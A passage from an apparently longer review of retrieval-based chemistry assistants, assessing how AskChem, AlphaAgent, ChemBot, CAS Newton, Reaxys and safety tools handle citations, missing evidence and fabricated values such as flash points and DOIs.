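In the same study, irrelevant passages reduced Qwen's accuracy on familiar questions from 78 to about 15 per cent. Leaving failed search results in the prompt may therefore make an answer labelled "from memory" much less accurate than it would be without them, so the assistant should write such answers in a separate call that omits the passages. Declining is still safer when the user wants a flash point or an exposure limit, since a wrong figure is far worse than having to search again. A labelled answer is probably more useful than none to a student who asks why THF dissolves Grignard reagents.

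### What may not carry over to chemistry

The question about Dallas commuters is the one in these tests most like a chemistry question, because its passage gives the right kind of figure for the wrong year. Most of the other gaps are easier to notice. A passage about a bobsleigh event, for example, contains no closing date that a model could give by mistake. The THF sheet does contain a flash point, under the right heading and in the right unit, but for a compound with nearly the same name as the one in the question. Fabrication rates from general tests may therefore underestimate how often assistants fabricate answers to questions about similar compounds.

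Chemists would also have to test Google's rater, like any model judge, on synonyms and neighbouring compounds, because its 93 per cent agreement was measured on 115 general questions.

Scores on technical text vary too much to assume that chemistry is harder or easier than average. On *FaithEval*'s biomedical questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a missing answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent on questions from a set built on web search results. The figures for GPT-4o were 59 and 18 per cent. Models may also have learned much more about common solvents such as THF than about an obscure ligand that appears in one paper, so a refusal rule that prevents wrong answers about the ligand could also block correct answers about THF.

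Methods that estimate confidence by comparing repeated answers need adjusting for numbers. If a model gives −10 °C, −11 °C and 14 °F for the same flash point, an exact comparison counts three different answers and gives very low confidence, though the values are almost the same. The method can also give high confidence to a value taken from another compound's sheet, because a model that reads −21.2 °C from the THF sheet will repeat it every time.

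Contradictions in chemistry are also less clear-cut than two names for a tiger. Sigma-Aldrich and Monument Chemical list flash points for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran that differ by one degree, which is ordinary measurement variation. Their melting points differ by 116 degrees because one of them is wrong. If an assistant reported every difference as a conflict, users would soon learn to ignore its warnings. It needs a tolerance for each property and must first check that both values refer to the same conditions.

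## What is reported from working chemistry assistants

Developers of chemistry assistants already use some of the remedies from the general experiments, such as checking the evidence before answering and attaching exact quotations. Their reports describe workable designs and some failures they noticed. The reports on AskChem, AlphaAgent and ChemBot all include scores, but none includes a fabrication rate.

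### AskChem

*AskChem* (Yan, Martiniani and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that searches claims instead of passages. A claim is a single finding that a language model has extracted from a paper. It is stored with a quotation, the paper's DOI (a permanent code that identifies a publication) and fields for details such as reactants, conditions and measurements. In July 2026 the index held 2.4 million claims from 147,000 papers. GPT-5-mini extracted claims from titles and abstracts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted them from full papers.

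One record concerns a nickel catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. Its quotation gives the Faradaic efficiency, the share of electric charge that goes into making carbon monoxide, as 98 per cent. The catalyst's name, the property and the value appear together, unlike in a chunk cut from page 7 of Sigma-Aldrich's safety sheet.

Searching claims instead of passages moves the risk of misreading to an earlier step. Instead of reading the original words for each answer, a model reads the paper once to extract claims, and any mistake carries over into every later answer that uses the record. Some context also gets lost. The quotation about the nickel catalyst omits the voltage, which a chemist would need to compare the catalyst with others. An empty search result is also harder to interpret, because the fact may be in a section that the extracting model never read.

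Yan and colleagues state that every claim has a verbatim quotation, but their appendix says that some claims from full papers have a pointer to the evidence instead. The automatic checks they describe confirm that the required fields are present and correctly formatted. Yan and colleagues do not mention searching the paper for the quoted words, and they acknowledge that the checks cannot prove that a claim interprets its source correctly. An expert on the team reviewed 148 links between claims, such as "supports" and "contradicts". Of the 146 that the expert could judge, 143 had the right type. This result does not measure the accuracy of the claims themselves.

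### What a working DOI proves

The team tested AskChem on 30 questions that need findings from several papers. Ten are about reaction conditions or materials, ten about how knowledge of a topic has changed, and ten about conflicting results. AskChem turns each question into three or four keyword searches and passes at most 40 claims to GPT-5.5, which writes the answer. The team compared AskChem with GPT-5.5 without documents, GPT-5.5 with a paper search tool called Paperclip, an Edison Scientific agent related to PaperQA2, and Google's NotebookLM.

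| Measure | GPT-5.5 alone | With AskChem | With Paperclip | Edison Scientific | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited DOIs that exist | 88.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 93.7% |
| Existing DOIs per answer | 9.6 | 18.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Cited papers on topic | 65.8% | 86.6% | 57.8% | 89.7% | 78.9% |
| Numbers in sentences with a citation | 8.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 29.2 | 0.1 |

Across the 30 answers, GPT-5.5 without documents cited roughly 38 DOIs that do not exist in CrossRef, a DOI registry. On a question about catalysts for converting carbon dioxide, 6 of its 14 DOIs were missing from the registry, while all 22 existed when it used AskChem. A model that copies DOIs from the records in its prompt should cite only DOIs that exist, but this is still an improvement for chemists, who can at least find every paper the answer cites.

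An existing DOI shows only that some publication has that code, so an assistant that cited a real paper about the wrong solvent would pass the test. All of Paperclip's DOIs existed, but only 57.8 per cent of the papers it cited were on topic, a lower share than GPT-5.5 achieved from memory.

Relevance is a stricter test, but a relevant paper may still not support the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored relevance from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as on topic, and its labels matched those of experts in 93 of 100 cases. It scored AskChem on extracted claims, and systems that search whole papers on titles and abstracts. This probably favours AskChem, since a specific claim looks more relevant than a general abstract of the same paper. Scoring the extracted claim also can't show whether it misstates the paper.

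The last measure in the table, which Yan and colleagues call "grounded specificity", counts numbers that appear in the same sentence as a citation, without checking whether the cited paper contains them. GPT-5.5 scored higher with no documents than with AskChem, so the measure is weak evidence of grounding.

The study includes no test of whether the cited papers support the answers, and no set of questions that the index cannot answer. Testing support would require comparing each cited sentence with its source, as expert graders did for PaperQA2's gene articles. Missing evidence is also harder to recognise with broad questions like the study's. A request for all reported catalysts will nearly always return a few, and an incomplete list can look complete. Narrower questions would make a cleaner test. Because the index is public, an outside evaluator could delete every claim about one compound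 and then ask about it.

Tay argues in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* that invented sources are a danger when a model answers from memory or with weak retrieval, and recommends checking sources with ordinary code. Code can confirm that a DOI exists, that a quotation appears in a paper, or that two registry numbers match. Deciding whether a paper supports a sentence usually takes a person or a model judge.

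### AlphaAgent

AlphaAgent, also from July 2026, searches more than 300,000 metallurgy papers and has an explicit procedure for weak evidence (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Skill-Contracted Agents for Evidence-Aware Materials Literature Analysis*). After each search, the model checks whether the results match the question's material, property, processing conditions and type of analysis. If anything is missing, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to a fixed limit. In one example on creep (slow deformation under load) in superalloys, the first two searches returned text that was too general. The third added terms for specific mechanisms, such as "dislocation climb", and found suitable evidence.

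AlphaAgent's check on the material should catch a tetrahydrofuran sheet retrieved in a search for 2-methyltetrahydrofuran. But if every search fails, AlphaAgent still writes an answer from the best attempt. Its rules require the answer to state the limits of the evidence and not to fill gaps from background knowledge. Li and colleagues write that these rules prevent the model from using such knowledge without saying so, but they do not measure this. In the *Know Or Not* experiments, GPT-4o still answered about four in ten of the unanswerable questions under a similarly strict prompt.

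Reviewers with doctoral-level training in materials science scored anonymous answers to 40 questions. They gave each answer 1 to 5 points each for accuracy, coverage, depth of explanation, readability, and "credibility and boundary awareness". The table shows the averages over all five criteria. The paper does not state how many reviewers took part or how often they agreed.

| System | 20 analytical questions | 20 conceptual questions |
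|---|---|---|
| AlphaAgent | 4.66 | 4.46 |
| GPT-5.5, without the index | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| Kimi-K2.6, without the index | 3.96 | 4.08 |
| Ordinary RAG with one search | 2.67 | 2.58 |

AlphaAgent scored 4.85 for boundary awareness on the analytical questions and 4.50 on the conceptual ones. This criterion comes closest to measuring abstention, because it rewards answers that avoid overclaiming and unsupported speculation. According to the paper, however, the reviewers received only the answers, so they could not check them against the retrieved passages. A cautious answer from memory could have earned full marks. The questions were also a weak test of reliance on documents, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 scored about 4 without the index.

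The ordinary RAG system used the same language model, index and number of passages as AlphaAgent, yet scored more than a point below the models that had no index. Li and colleagues found that some of its answers relied on information about unrelated alloy families, an error similar to using the wrong solvent's flash point. AlphaAgent's much higher scores suggest that its procedure helps, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the evidence check from the effects of query rewriting and repeated search, which the ordinary system also lacked.

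### ChemBot and another hackathon project

*From Knowledge to Action* (2026) describes 88 projects from a two-day hackathon in September 2025 on language models for materials science and chemistry. One of them, ChemBot, retrieves passages from research papers and uses BioGPT, a Microsoft model for biomedical text, to write answers.

ChemBot's developers state that retrieval "significantly reduces hallucinations" compared with BioGPT alone, but they give no hallucination rate for either version. They report 67 per cent accuracy on 50 questions, which would be 33.5 correct answers, so they may have rounded the figure or given partial credit. They give no score for BioGPT alone, so readers cannot calculate the gain in accuracy. It is also unclear which model produced the result, because the project links to a "Fine-tuned BioGPT" that the developers label as gpt-oss 20B, which is a different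 model, made by OpenAI. These gaps are understandable in a two-day project, but they leave the claim about hallucinations without published evidence.

Another team at the hackathon did check a sample of its output. The team used two models to extract the compositions and crystal structures of high-entropy oxides (oxides that combine several metals) from 1,773 abstracts. Mistral Large produced 757 entries and gpt-oss-120b produced 369. In a manual check of 25 random entries from each set, 76 per cent of Mistral's were accurate, compared with 96 per cent of gpt-oss's.

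If those samples are representative, Mistral produced about 575 correct entries and 182 wrong ones, while gpt-oss produced about 354 correct and 15 wrong. This resembles the trade-off between coverage and selective accuracy. But the samples are small, and the team does not report how many errors were made-up entries and how many were misreadings of the documents.

### Commercial search assistants

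CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, sells the SciFinder database, and Elsevier sells its competitor, Reaxys. CAS's product page, launch announcement and user advice for its assistant, CAS Newton, give no error or abstention rate, and neither do Elsevier's February 2026 release notes for Reaxys.

SearchSense, an older CAS tool, returns stored records instead of writing answers. According to CAS's *Training and transparency in the world of AI*, a small language model interprets the question and a search engine returns records that CAS scientists have curated. CAS promises "Real Answers, No Hallucinations" on the page but gives no figures. A program that only displays stored records cannot make up a flash point, but it can still misread the question and return the wrong compound.

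In Ohio State University's *A Beginner's Guide to SciFinder*, a CAS representative says that SciFinder's AI search does not show exactly how it builds a query, so a user who gets no results can't easily tell whether the database lacks the fact or the program searched for the wrong thing.

CAS Newton, which launched in April 2026, writes answers with citations. CAS's *Agentic AI grounded in trusted science* reports that 83 per cent of users trust its results more than those of general AI tools. In the launch announcement, CAS (2026) reports a similar result for three out of four respondents. Neither page gives the number of people surveyed. Trust is also a poor measure of accuracy, because users might well trust an assistant more if it always answers than if it often reports finding nothing.

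According to the product page, curated data and expert testing reduce the risk of hallucinations. The page describes every answer as grounded in CAS's own collection, but it also says the AI "primarily relies" on curated company data, which leaves room for other sources. Newton can predict properties as well as look them up. If nobody has measured a compound's flash point, a prediction could be useful, as long as the user can tell that it isn't a measurement.

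The most candid documentation is CAS's advice for the patent-search version of Newton. CAS warns that broad or ambiguous prompts produce "best-guess responses" and that the assistant sometimes chooses the wrong search field, although it usually corrects itself. Users can see its commands in a log. If one database does not support searches for numerical properties, Newton tries another. The advice does not cover what response Newton gives when none of the databases contains the answer.

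Elsevier introduced plain-language searching of 121 million documents in *Reaxys AI search* (2025). According to *AI-enhanced Quick Search and literature summarization* (2026), Reaxys now also writes summaries from the titles and abstracts of up to 20 documents. It provides no summary for searches by chemical structure or registry number, or for searches for structured data such as reaction conditions. These limits depend on the type of query, not on whether the documents contain the answer. A plain-language question about the flash point of 2-methyltetrahydrofuran might qualify for a summary, although abstracts seldom include flash points. The release notes do not describe what the summary would contain if the flash point were missing.

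### Assistants for safety and regulation

A sample answer from Salus Safety, a workplace-safety assistant, lists 20 source records. One links to Sigma-Aldrich's safety sheet for toluene and shows text from its first page, including the product name and registry number. This text could help a user notice a citation to the wrong solvent's sheet, although few people will check 20 records. The sample does not show how often the assistant's answers are right.

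*RegExtract* (2026), a benchmark from October, covers regulations on PFAS, a large group of persistent fluorinated chemicals. It pairs every extracted value with the passage that supports it. The paper warns that models may extract the wrong information and recommends that such tools assist compliance professionals rather than replace them. A supporting quotation makes a wrong value easier to catch, but it cannot confirm that a value is missing. If an assistant reports that a regulation sets no limit for a substance, a compliance officer has no sentence to check and may have to read the whole document.
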